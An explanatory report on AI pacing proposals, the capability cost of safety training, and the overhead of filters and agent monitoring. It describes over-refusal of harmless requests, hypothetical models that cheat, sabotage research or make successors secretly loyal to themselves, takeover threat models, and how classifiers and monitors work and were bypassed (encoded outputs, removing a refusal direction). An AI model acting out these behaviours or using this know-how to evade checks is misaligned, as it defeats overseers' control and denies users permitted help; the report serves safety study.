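On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

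Their reasoning differs from Amodei's. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, the case for a limit would remain even if the alignment tax were zero, because people could still lose control of their future to an aligned system.

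OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score means better prediction. The week before, Pachocki had proposed that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

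In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It covers only pretraining and leaves out the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal therefore matter, because a company could stay below a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable.

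Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The education technology writer Stephen Downes, in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair about the current version, which doesn't yet prevent anyone from training anything, but too harsh on the principle, since a limit that rises only after a company proves its safeguards could be very strict.

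### Building the brakes

Before these essays, employees of the leading companies had asked for the means to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement that now has 1,386 signatures, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It says AI progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down first.

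The statement calls for the ability to slow down but does not specify when to use it. This helps explain the range of people who signed, including Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Google DeepMind. Jan Leike also signed, although he thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing will work only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

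Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) gives a more detailed argument for having this option. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, names three "security factors" in developing advanced AI. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

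Suppose the developer of Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, needs 18 months to learn how to make its successor safe, but can build that successor in 12. With good risk evaluation, the developer would know it wasn't ready. Faster safety research might cut the 18 months to 15. Even then, the developer, and any rival that could build the same thing, would need to be able to wait the other three months.

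Carlsmith thinks AI systems that do alignment research could help a lot, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but even those systems would need time. He says that people who admit survival might require restraint, but oppose it anyway, are in effect saying that in those cases "our plan is to die". His argument is a strong reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that such cases are likely or that restraint would work in practice. He considers the second question much harder than the first.

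### The first critical attempt

The best-known case for stopping is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so they can't choose exactly what the systems will want. A superintelligence that wanted something even slightly wrong could pursue it at humanity's expense, and people wouldn't be able to stop it.

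Much of their argument rests on the difference between AI systems too weak to overpower humanity and systems that could. Researchers can develop and test their alignment methods only on the weak systems, but the methods then have to work on the first system strong enough to take over. Yudkowsky has long called this the "first critical try".

Suppose the AI model Larch behaves perfectly in 10,000 tests but never has a real opportunity to take control of the world, because it lacks the ability. Its developer can simulate such an opportunity, but Larch may notice that the situation is fake or fail to see what it could do. A much stronger successor might one day have a real opportunity. If its good behaviour had depended on never having one, the earlier tests would not have revealed that.

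The developer of an ordinary product can fix a fault and try again, but an AI system that had already taken control could prevent the fix. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the problem of repairing a space probe, except that failure would kill everyone.

If a system takes over and can prevent anyone from correcting it, people clearly don't get another attempt. It is much less certain that methods that work on weaker systems will fail on the first one capable of taking over. Adrià Garriga-Alonso expects progress to be smooth, in which case each model will be only slightly stronger than one that researchers have already studied. There would still be a first critical attempt, but it would involve a smaller jump in capability. Rapid recursive self-improvement would make that jump larger, which is why many people who disagree with Yudkowsky still want to prevent it.

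Pachocki's evidence supports part of the worry. His company's agents applied one rule in an unfamiliar situation and ignored the spirit of others, so training that looked adequate had not fully carried over. But people could detect and study this failure, so it can't show what would happen with a system they couldn't correct.

In November 2025, MIRI researchers drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, far fewer than GPT-4's training probably took. Governments would track advanced AI chips and inspect how their owners used them. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems. The halt would last until development could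 continue without the risk of catastrophe. The researchers acknowledged that governments didn't yet have the will to agree to such a treaty.

### How much time is enough

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, while MIRI proposes a halt with no fixed end. Eli Lifland, who thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, falls somewhere between the two. A proposal that would satisfy Amodei can therefore look almost worthless to someone who wants a halt.

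The mathematician Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day wait would barely slow development. He supposes that, once AI systems are building their successors, Anthropic would be unable to stop them after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

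Even 84 days overstates the delay, because Häggström assumes that research halts during each wait. In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model. If each new model let them work twice as fast as the last, they would do seven days' worth of the faster work during a 14-day wait. Each wait would then delay them by only seven days, and all six by 42. On the same assumptions, the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants the law to require would add six to nine months. That is a serious delay but still short of the year he hopes for, so he would also need the capability thresholds in his fifth principle.

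The delay is longer when the new model speeds up research more. If the model let researchers work ten times as fast, a 14-day wait would delay their work by almost 13 days. The rule therefore restricts companies most when AI is speeding up research most, which is when Amodei most wants to slow them down.

The AI Futures Project, which annawang cites, has suggested a stricter version that would allow only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

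### Whether a halt is feasible

Amodei rejects a halt because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes it can be safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that powerful AI couldn't be safe. Häggström answers that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its rivals do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position Mowshowitz has also defended against criticism from the blogger Scott Alexander.

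International rivalry complicates slowing as well as stopping. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If they alone slowed down by a year or two, they could lose that lead, so Amodei's plan depends on slowing China too, through agreements and controls on chip exports. From the other side, the Huxiu commentary argues that a follower who slows down will never catch up, and that international standards would turn the leaders' position into law. President Donald Trump has also rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

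Carlsmith thinks governments' one real advantage is that frontier AI needs large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Better algorithms are much harder to monitor, and they make any hidden chips more useful. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, then after five years 1,000 secret chips could do the work of 32,000 today. A halt that didn't also stop algorithmic research would become harder to enforce each year, which is why MIRI's treaty restricts research as well as computing.

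In one respect, though, stopping may be easier than slowing. Stopping requires only what Carlsmith calls "red-lighting", or forbidding further progress. Slowing also requires "green-lighting", or deciding that a developer has done enough safety work to take the next step. He thinks an international body would struggle to make these decisions unless its member countries shared algorithms and other secrets. It might also concentrate power over AI in very few hands. Amodei's plan is less drastic than MIRI's, but it requires governments to agree repeatedly on what counts as safe.

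### Learning from stronger models

The two camps also disagree about whether alignment research needs ever more capable models. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that it does, or at least that it did in 2023. Pachocki gives two examples of safety methods that came out of general AI progress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was part of building the first AI assistants, and researchers could monitor chains of thought only once reasoning models produced them. If companies had stopped before either development, researchers would have had fewer safety methods to work with.

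This is good evidence that stopping in 2020 would have had a downside, but weaker evidence against stopping now. If today's models really are an almost endless source of insight, researchers could spend years studying them without building anything stronger. Amodei's argument explains why time is more valuable now than in 2023, but not why one or two years is the right amount.

Yudkowsky and Soares face the opposite difficulty, because if lessons from weak systems don't carry over to strong ones, a long halt spent studying weak systems might not solve the problem either. They hope people will find another way forward, perhaps by first making humans more intelligent. People who stop because they distrust experiments need another reason for confidence before they can start again, and so far they have offered little beyond the hope that better theory, or better theorists, will provide one.

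### Who gains from a slowdown

Some critics suspect that companies want to slow down for commercial reasons. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, a September 2026 EconoTimes article republished from The Conversation, suggests several. A voluntary slowdown might delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and chip controls could stop smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. Companies could also use the time to earn back what they have spent on their models, and if progress was about to level off, they could present the slowdown as a safety measure.

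Two 2026 reports count against the last suggestion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for worrying about a problem he could act on, but also reports that AI had just solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

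Amodei's proposals don't fit the theory about avoiding strict laws very well either. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his view that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every AI regulation. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

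The charge about competitors is harder to dismiss. The rules would not apply to most small developers, only to companies at or near the frontier, but a company that caught up would face the same costs as the leaders. Amodei openly wants export controls to hold back Chinese developers. A rule can be necessary for safety and still benefit the companies that ask for it, so the charge is a better reason to examine each provision than to reject them all.

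Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's race to the top, and his criticism doesn't depend on the company having bad motives. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems and that Anthropic sometimes gives up short-term gains to do the right thing. But he argues that by competing to build the best models and follow the best practices, Anthropic encourages its rivals to do both. He thinks its best practices are still "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so spreading them might not make up for the faster development. Amodei defends being in the lead because it brings the most influence, but Mowshowitz points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place has some too.

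Anthropic's waiting period shows how far competition limits what a company will do on its own. Amodei wants the law to require at least 60 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14. The Straits Times sees the shorter wait as a sign of pressure from investors who want new models quickly. Häggström thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer wait even without a guarantee that OpenAI and others will follow.

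## Does safety training make models less capable?

Safety training can make a model less capable, but how much less depends heavily on how developers do the training. In published experiments, the loss ranges from nothing measurable to two-thirds of a model's reasoning score.

### Why training for one goal can damage another

Most of a language model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, contribute to many abilities, so training that improves one ability can harm another. Suppose Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, would refuse dangerous requests more reliably if training raised one weight and lowered another, but its mathematical ability depends on the second weight staying high. If the safety examples contain no mathematics, nothing in the training will correct the damage. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

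Safety training doesn't have to cause this damage. It might change only weights that have little effect on mathematics, or happen to move the second weight in the direction that helps with mathematics. A developer can also mix mathematics problems into the safety training, so that any damage leads to wrong answers, which the training then corrects.

A model can also pick up a bad habit without losing any knowledge. If every safety example has one sentence of reasoning followed by a refusal, the model may start to write only one sentence of reasoning for algebra problems too.

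### Early results with human feedback

Some of the first measurements came from Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) began with a method that doesn't change a model's weights. They took 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, 4,600 words in all, and put them before each question as a prompt. On two Python coding tests, the prompt made small models significantly worse, apparently by confusing them, but made models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights noticeably better.

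They also trained models to behave the same way without the prompt. Both methods slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a word-prediction test, by an amount that didn't depend much on the model's size. But changing the format of the test questions changed the scores far more than the prompt did. They warned that stronger alignment methods might reduce performance more.

OpenAI soon tried a stronger method. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT using RLHF. After the model had learned to imitate good answers, they trained it further to make this quantity as large as possible:

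average of [ *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ) ] + γ × average of log π(*z*)

- The first term, *r*(*x*, *y*), is the reward model's prediction of how much people will like answer *y* to prompt *x*.
- The second term is a penalty for drifting. π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability before this stage of training. With β at 0.02, doubling an answer's probability costs about 0.014 points of reward.
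- The last term rewards the model for still predicting passages *z* from GPT-3's original training text. The number γ sets how much this matters.

With γ at zero, the model lost ability on several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues then set γ to 27.8, which brought much of it back. These are the scores of the largest model, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with original text mixed in |
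|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The model regained everything it had lost on HellaSwag, nearly 80% of the loss on SQuAD and nearly 70% in translation, but only 15% on DROP. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it regained about three-quarters of the loss on DROP.

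Strengthening the drift penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, was not a substitute for training on the old material. In a smaller model, even multiplying β by 100 failed to restore the scores on DROP and SQuAD. Including the old material doubled the length of this stage of training, so it reduced the loss in performance but made development slower.

The development tax was still small. Imitation training took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing and RLHF took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining, so alignment added about 1.8%. A petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second. The 1.8% leaves out experimental runs, staff and the about 40 contractors who wrote and ranked answers, which helps explain why Jan Leike's estimate of the full development cost was higher, at 5–20%.

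InstructGPT was an improvement by the standard that mattered to customers. The contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and only about 18% of customers' requests were the question-answering and classification tasks that standard tests mostly measure. But OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to put helpfulness first, and it usually followed harmful instructions, so these results are weak evidence about how teaching a model to refuse affects its capabilities.

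### Why larger models lost less

The next month, Anthropic trained models to be both helpful and harmless. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected one set of comparisons of which answer was more helpful and another of which was more harmful. The goals conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of the two largely solved this.

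Small models did worse on a wide range of tests after safety training, a loss that Bai and colleagues called a "severe" alignment tax. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before on questions without worked examples, and about as well as before on questions with them. The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The training also improved programming in models that already specialised in code.

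Bai and colleagues attribute the difference partly to catastrophic forgetting, though they did not test this directly. Earlier research had found that larger models learn new tasks better and forget less of what they already know. This fits Young's theory that wider models have more room to keep safety and capability apart.

The details of training evidently matter as well as model size. InstructGPT had 175 billion weights, more than three times as many as Anthropic's largest model, yet its HellaSwag score fell until OpenAI mixed the original training text back in. Anthropic's large models improved on the same test without that step.

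Later work still found an alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which RLHF reduced performance on translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Of the remedies the study tested, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF worked best, but a slight loss remained.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

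Reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering, revived the question. *Safety Tax* (2025), by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, found that training a model to reason made it better at hard problems but less safe. Training it afterward to refuse harmful requests restored its safety but made it worse at reasoning. Huang's team compared two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the model safer also harmed its reasoning more.

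Their harsher set, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful request with a fixed, very short piece of reasoning, such as a statement that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. Two other teams have since trained models on it. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model with 7 billion weights. The training raised its average safety score from 38.3% to 99.5% but lowered its average on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, its score fell from 81.4% to 10.2%.

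The second team found a much smaller loss of capability. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five smaller models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. After training on the same safety examples, the version with 7 billion weights lost 16.8 points, mostly because its score on a programming test fell from 77.4% to 31.1%, while the version with 32 billion lost only 0.3 points.

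Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, published a formula for this tax:

*T* = max(0, *J*(θ₀) − *J*(θ))

Here θ₀ is the model's weights before safety training, θ is its weights after training, and *J* is the average score on harmless reasoning problems. For Larch's earlier drop from 80% to 76%, the tax is four points. If Larch had risen to 82% instead, the tax would be zero, because the formula never gives a negative value.

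Sun and colleagues also calculated that the tax on reasoning from a single small step of training is approximately −η(*g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ), where η is the step size, *g*ₛ lists the changes to the weights that would most improve safety, and *g*ᵣ lists those that would most improve reasoning. The dot means multiplying matching entries in the two lists and adding the results.

Suppose safety training would change Larch's two weights by +3 and −1, while changes of 0 and +2 would improve reasoning. The sum is 3 × 0 + (−1) × 2 = −2, so the training would make reasoning worse and the tax is positive. If safety training had raised the second weight instead, the sum would have been positive and the step would have improved reasoning.

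### Four remedies

#### Better-matched training data

Safety examples for reasoning models often come from a different, stronger model. Xie and colleagues suspected that training on another model's writing caused much of the loss in capability. They had the model they were training rewrite each example in its own words, and kept the original whenever the rewrite rambled or commented on the task instead of doing it.

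This recovered about 30 of the 39 points lost with DirectRefusal. The gain was only 3.4 points with STAR-1, a more carefully made set of examples, so mismatch is probably not the only cause. Ten examples were also enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model could already recognise harmful requests.

#### A different reasoning structure

Reasoning models tested by In and colleagues were nearly perfect at identifying harmful requests but often helped anyway. One model reasoned that a sexist email about a colleague would be unethical, then wrote it because the user had asked. The researchers argue that training on mathematics and code teaches a model to understand a problem and then solve it, without first deciding whether it should.

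Their method, AltTrain, trains the model to restate the request, judge whether it is harmful, and solve it only if it is not. The training uses 1,000 examples and takes about an hour on a single graphics processor for a model with 8 billion weights.

#### Low-rank updates

Another option is to limit how much the training can change. A model's weights are stored in large tables, and in a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, ordinary training can change all 16 million numbers independently. A rank-1 update, the simplest kind of low-rank update, builds the whole change from one list of 4,000 numbers for the rows and another for the columns, so training sets only 8,000 numbers.

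*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that rank-1 updates gave the best balance of safety and reasoning. When training was allowed to change the model more than the safety task required, the model's other abilities got worse.

#### Verifiable rewards

Sun and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning instead of having them imitate examples. Their method, SAVeR², rewards a model for recognising danger in its reasoning, producing nothing malicious, answering consistently with its reasoning, and offering useful alternatives when it refuses. They call these rewards verifiable, though another language model, GPT-4o, assigns the scores.

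The training also includes mathematics, programming and other problems. Whenever a safety step would make the model worse at these, the method removes the part of the step that would do so. In the Larch example, it would keep the +3 and drop the −1.

Sun and colleagues prove that this removes the main part of the tax when the steps are small. The proof covers only the reasoning problems used at each step, and the method is designed to pick those that conflict least with safety. Abilities more at risk from safety training may therefore get less protection.

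#### Results compared

The table compares the four remedies with plain DirectRefusal training. R1-7B refers to the same model throughout. For the tests by In and colleagues, the safety score is 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests the model helped with.

| Training | Model | Safety before → after | Reasoning before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal, Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | 38.3 → 99.5 | 57.8 → 18.5 |
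| DirectRefusal, In and colleagues | R1-7B | 17.8 → 93.2 | 72.6 → 55.8 |
| Better-matched data (reworded DirectRefusal), Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | 38.3 → 96.3 | 57.8 → 48.7 |
| Different reasoning structure, In and colleagues | R1-7B | 17.8 → 85.7 | 72.6 → 69.5 |
| Low-rank updates, *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* | Several | Similar to full training | Close to original |
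| Verifiable rewards, Sun and colleagues | R1-7B | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 |

The teams used different tests, so the changes within each row mean more than the differences between rows. SAVeR² has the smallest measured average loss, but its score on one programming test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Sun and colleagues' version with 14 billion weights scored half a point higher on reasoning, which could easily be chance. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, and one fewer correct answer there would have turned the average gain into a slight loss.

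Laboratories' scores for the same model differ by more than the safety taxes that remain. Before any safety training, In and colleagues measured R1-7B at 84.6% on the 500 mathematics problems, while Sun and colleagues measured it at 92.8%. On the same programming test, they measured it at 77.4% and 89.6% respectively. These differences don't invalidate the results, because each team compares its own before-and-after scores, but they are a reason not to make much of a one-point tax.

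Reasoning scores also don't measure one important side effect of safety training. A model can keep all its mathematical ability and still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. R1-7B refused none of these questions before AltTrain and 31.6% after it. Tripling the number of training examples cut this to 2.4%, while safety and reasoning improved slightly. On three similar tests of Sun and colleagues' method, the refusal rate rose from 4.7% in the original model to 47.7%, or to 22.3% when they added harmless examples.

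### How far these results carry over

These experiments show that a large safety tax on reasoning often comes from a fault in the training method, and that changes that take fairly few resources can remove most of it. They are less informative about the most capable models, because most of them used open models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights, and Bai and colleagues had warned that results from small models could be misleading about large ones.

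Larger models may well lose less capability from safety training. Among the models that In and colleagues trained on DirectRefusal, the loss of capability fell steadily from 7 billion weights to 32 billion, although the smallest model lost less than a point. Sun and colleagues also applied their method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Its score for recognising danger in its reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, while its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 1.3 points.

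The tests also cover only part of alignment. Refusing to help a criminal mainly protects against misuse. Larch could refuse every request for a weapon and still cheat on its programming tasks or sabotage its developer's research. Training a model not to cheat, or rewarding sound reasoning steps as well as right answers, could affect its capabilities quite differently from training it to refuse.

### Building safety into pretraining

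One study measured something closer to alignment in the full sense. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about badly behaved AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying the text about AI in their training data. Then they gave each model thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

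A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the text reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents in which AI systems faced similar choices and behaved well reduced it to 9%, though these documents made up only about 1% of the text. Adding documents about misbehaving AI instead raised it to 51%.

Tice and colleagues wrote the invented documents to match the situations in these questions, which makes the 9% less impressive. But they also tested the models on questions from other sources that none of the documents matched, and the rate of bad choices still fell from 40% to 6%. The benefit also lasted through later training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. After that training, with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, compared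 with 9% for the model trained on the good examples.

Including the good examples throughout pretraining modestly reduced the average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, from 49% to 45%. Adding them only near the end reduced it by about two points and kept most of the benefit, so a developer could try the method on an existing model without starting again. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered the average by about one point.

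Each of these models took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the team could not repeat the runs to see how much scores vary by chance. The questions are a weak substitute for observing real behaviour, because a model that picks the better of two written options might act differently during a long task with access to other computers. The method also did not stop models from becoming broadly misaligned after later training on narrowly harmful material.

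Developers can also filter training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, applied this to open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Retraining can easily remove a model's refusals, but someone who wants a filtered model's help with a weapon must first teach it the missing knowledge. According to Tice and colleagues, thorough filtering can leave a model deeply ignorant of the subjects that were filtered out.

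Filtering dangerous material out of training data is meant to remove some abilities. A model with no knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus can't explain it to a terrorist, or to a scientist developing a vaccine. How much useful ability is lost depends on how precisely a developer can separate the dangerous material from the useful material around it. Filtering also doesn't make a model follow its developer's intentions, so it can complement alignment training but not replace it.

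### Who pays in other languages

Most of these tests are in English, but safety training can reduce a model's usefulness more in other languages. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models, each with 27 billion to 72 billion weights, to versions with the safety training largely removed. They made these versions by finding the direction in each model's internal state associated with refusing and removing it from the weights.

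The researchers gave both versions of each model harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another AI model judged which answer was more helpful. They define the safety cost in a language as the probability that the version without safety training wins. If it won 60% of the comparisons in Korean and 50% in English, the safety cost would be ten percentage points higher in Korean.

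The loss in capability was larger outside English in most cases. Users of many other languages also got less protection from harmful answers. Chinese users often got about as much protection as English users, but the capability loss in Chinese was still larger in most of the models. One model, Qwen3, seemed to lose little capability in several languages, but only because its safeguards often failed in them.

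Refusals explained most of the performance gap between the versions with and without safety training on the hardest questions, but only a small part of it on the others. Even when both versions answered, the one with safety training tended to give less practical detail and cover less of the topic, a difference that counting refusals would not detect.

The measure counts how often an answer is worse, not by how much, so a slightly vaguer reply counts the same as a useless one. Removing the refusal direction also isn't quite the same as never doing the safety training. Still, Yoon and colleagues compare two versions of the same model in each language, so a model that is weaker in Thai does not automatically show a higher tax there. A developer that measures the tax only in English could easily underestimate the loss for people who use the model in other languages.

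## What safeguards, monitoring and pauses have cost developers

Besides safety training, which changes the model itself, developers put filters and monitors around a model and sometimes stop work until these are good enough. Anthropic has reduced the computing cost of one set of filters to about 1%, but OpenAI's monitoring of AI agents during training costs about 20%. The 2026 pauses of known length lasted from less than a week to at least six weeks.

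### How filters became cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the company's best-known filters, which are meant to stop people from tricking a model into helping them make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of rules in ordinary English about which content was acceptable. A language model used the rules to write many examples of harmless and harmful text, and the researchers used these to train two classifiers. One checks what the user asks, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off.

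An early version of the filters refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. The improved version cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It used 23.7% more computing power than the model without filters and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cut the extra computing to about 1% and the filters' refusal rate on ordinary requests to 0.05%.

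The old output classifier checked the model's answer without the question, so an attacker could ask the model to write about dangerous chemicals in a code that looked innocent by itself. The new classifier checks the question and answer together, which takes more computing. The system saves computing overall by running this classifier on very few conversations. A first check that uses much less computing screens every conversation and passes on only those that look suspicious.

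The check that uses little compute includes a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The model has already calculated that state to write its answer, so the probe requires little extra computation. Suppose Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, has 100 billion weights and an internal state of 10,000 numbers. Larch does roughly 100 billion multiplications for each fragment of text, and the probe adds 10,000.

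If the first check adds 0.1% to Larch's computing and sends 2% of conversations to a full classifier that would add 40% by reading everything, the total overhead is 0.1% + (2% × 40%), or 0.9%. Two stages can also reduce wrongful refusals, because when the first check raises a false alarm, the full classifier reviews the conversation and the user usually notices nothing.

Even when the average refusal rate is low, a few people can be refused often. Someone planning a holiday will almost never trigger a filter for biological weapons, but a scientist who studies viruses might do so every week. A rate of one refusal in 2,000 requests could be trivial for the company but a serious nuisance in a few laboratories.

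### Giving some users a weaker model

A developer can also answer a risky request with a less capable model instead of refusing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. It had restricted an earlier model of the same class because of that model's hacking ability.

Sending a request to a weaker model hurts users less than refusing it, provided the weaker model can do the job. Suppose Larch's developer sends 2% of programming requests to an older model that solves 60% of them, while Larch would have solved 76%. The overall success rate falls by only about a third of a percentage point, but it falls by 16 points for the people whose requests go to the older model. If most of them are security engineers testing their own systems, the safeguard has made defence harder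 as well as attack.

Security companies have made a similar complaint about limits on other models. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Nick Mo, the head of one such company, who says that criminals already use open models with their safeguards removed. He argues that limiting what legitimate customers can do makes them less safe. His objection is weaker the further the restricted model is ahead of the open ones.

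### Monitoring agents during training

Filters on conversations mostly protect against misuse by users. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a newer monitoring system, meant to protect against harmful actions by a model that the company is still training or testing.

The monitoring also works in stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing to examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and everything that happened before. The investigators check for unauthorised access, stolen data, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards.

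OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something concerning. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. False alarms can therefore use up research time as well as computing.

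OpenAI requires this monitoring for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools, such as a web browser, during reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra, a stronger model that was then unreleased, OpenAI requires it whenever the model uses tools. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to produce their output, though the figure varies a lot between tasks.

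The 20% doesn't apply to pretraining, updates to a model's weights, or ordinary use of older models. If monitored work accounted for half of Larch's training budget, the same monitoring would add 10% to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring.

OpenAI's staged system has an overhead of 20%, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's, but the two do different jobs. Anthropic's filters check for a few kinds of dangerous content in conversations that are nearly all harmless. OpenAI's investigators have to follow an agent through a long task and work out whether an unusual action was sabotage or a strange way of fixing a bug. They probably have to examine a larger share of the work, and each examination takes longer. OpenAI might reduce its overhead as Anthropic did, but agents that do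 longer tasks and hide more of their reasoning could raise it again.

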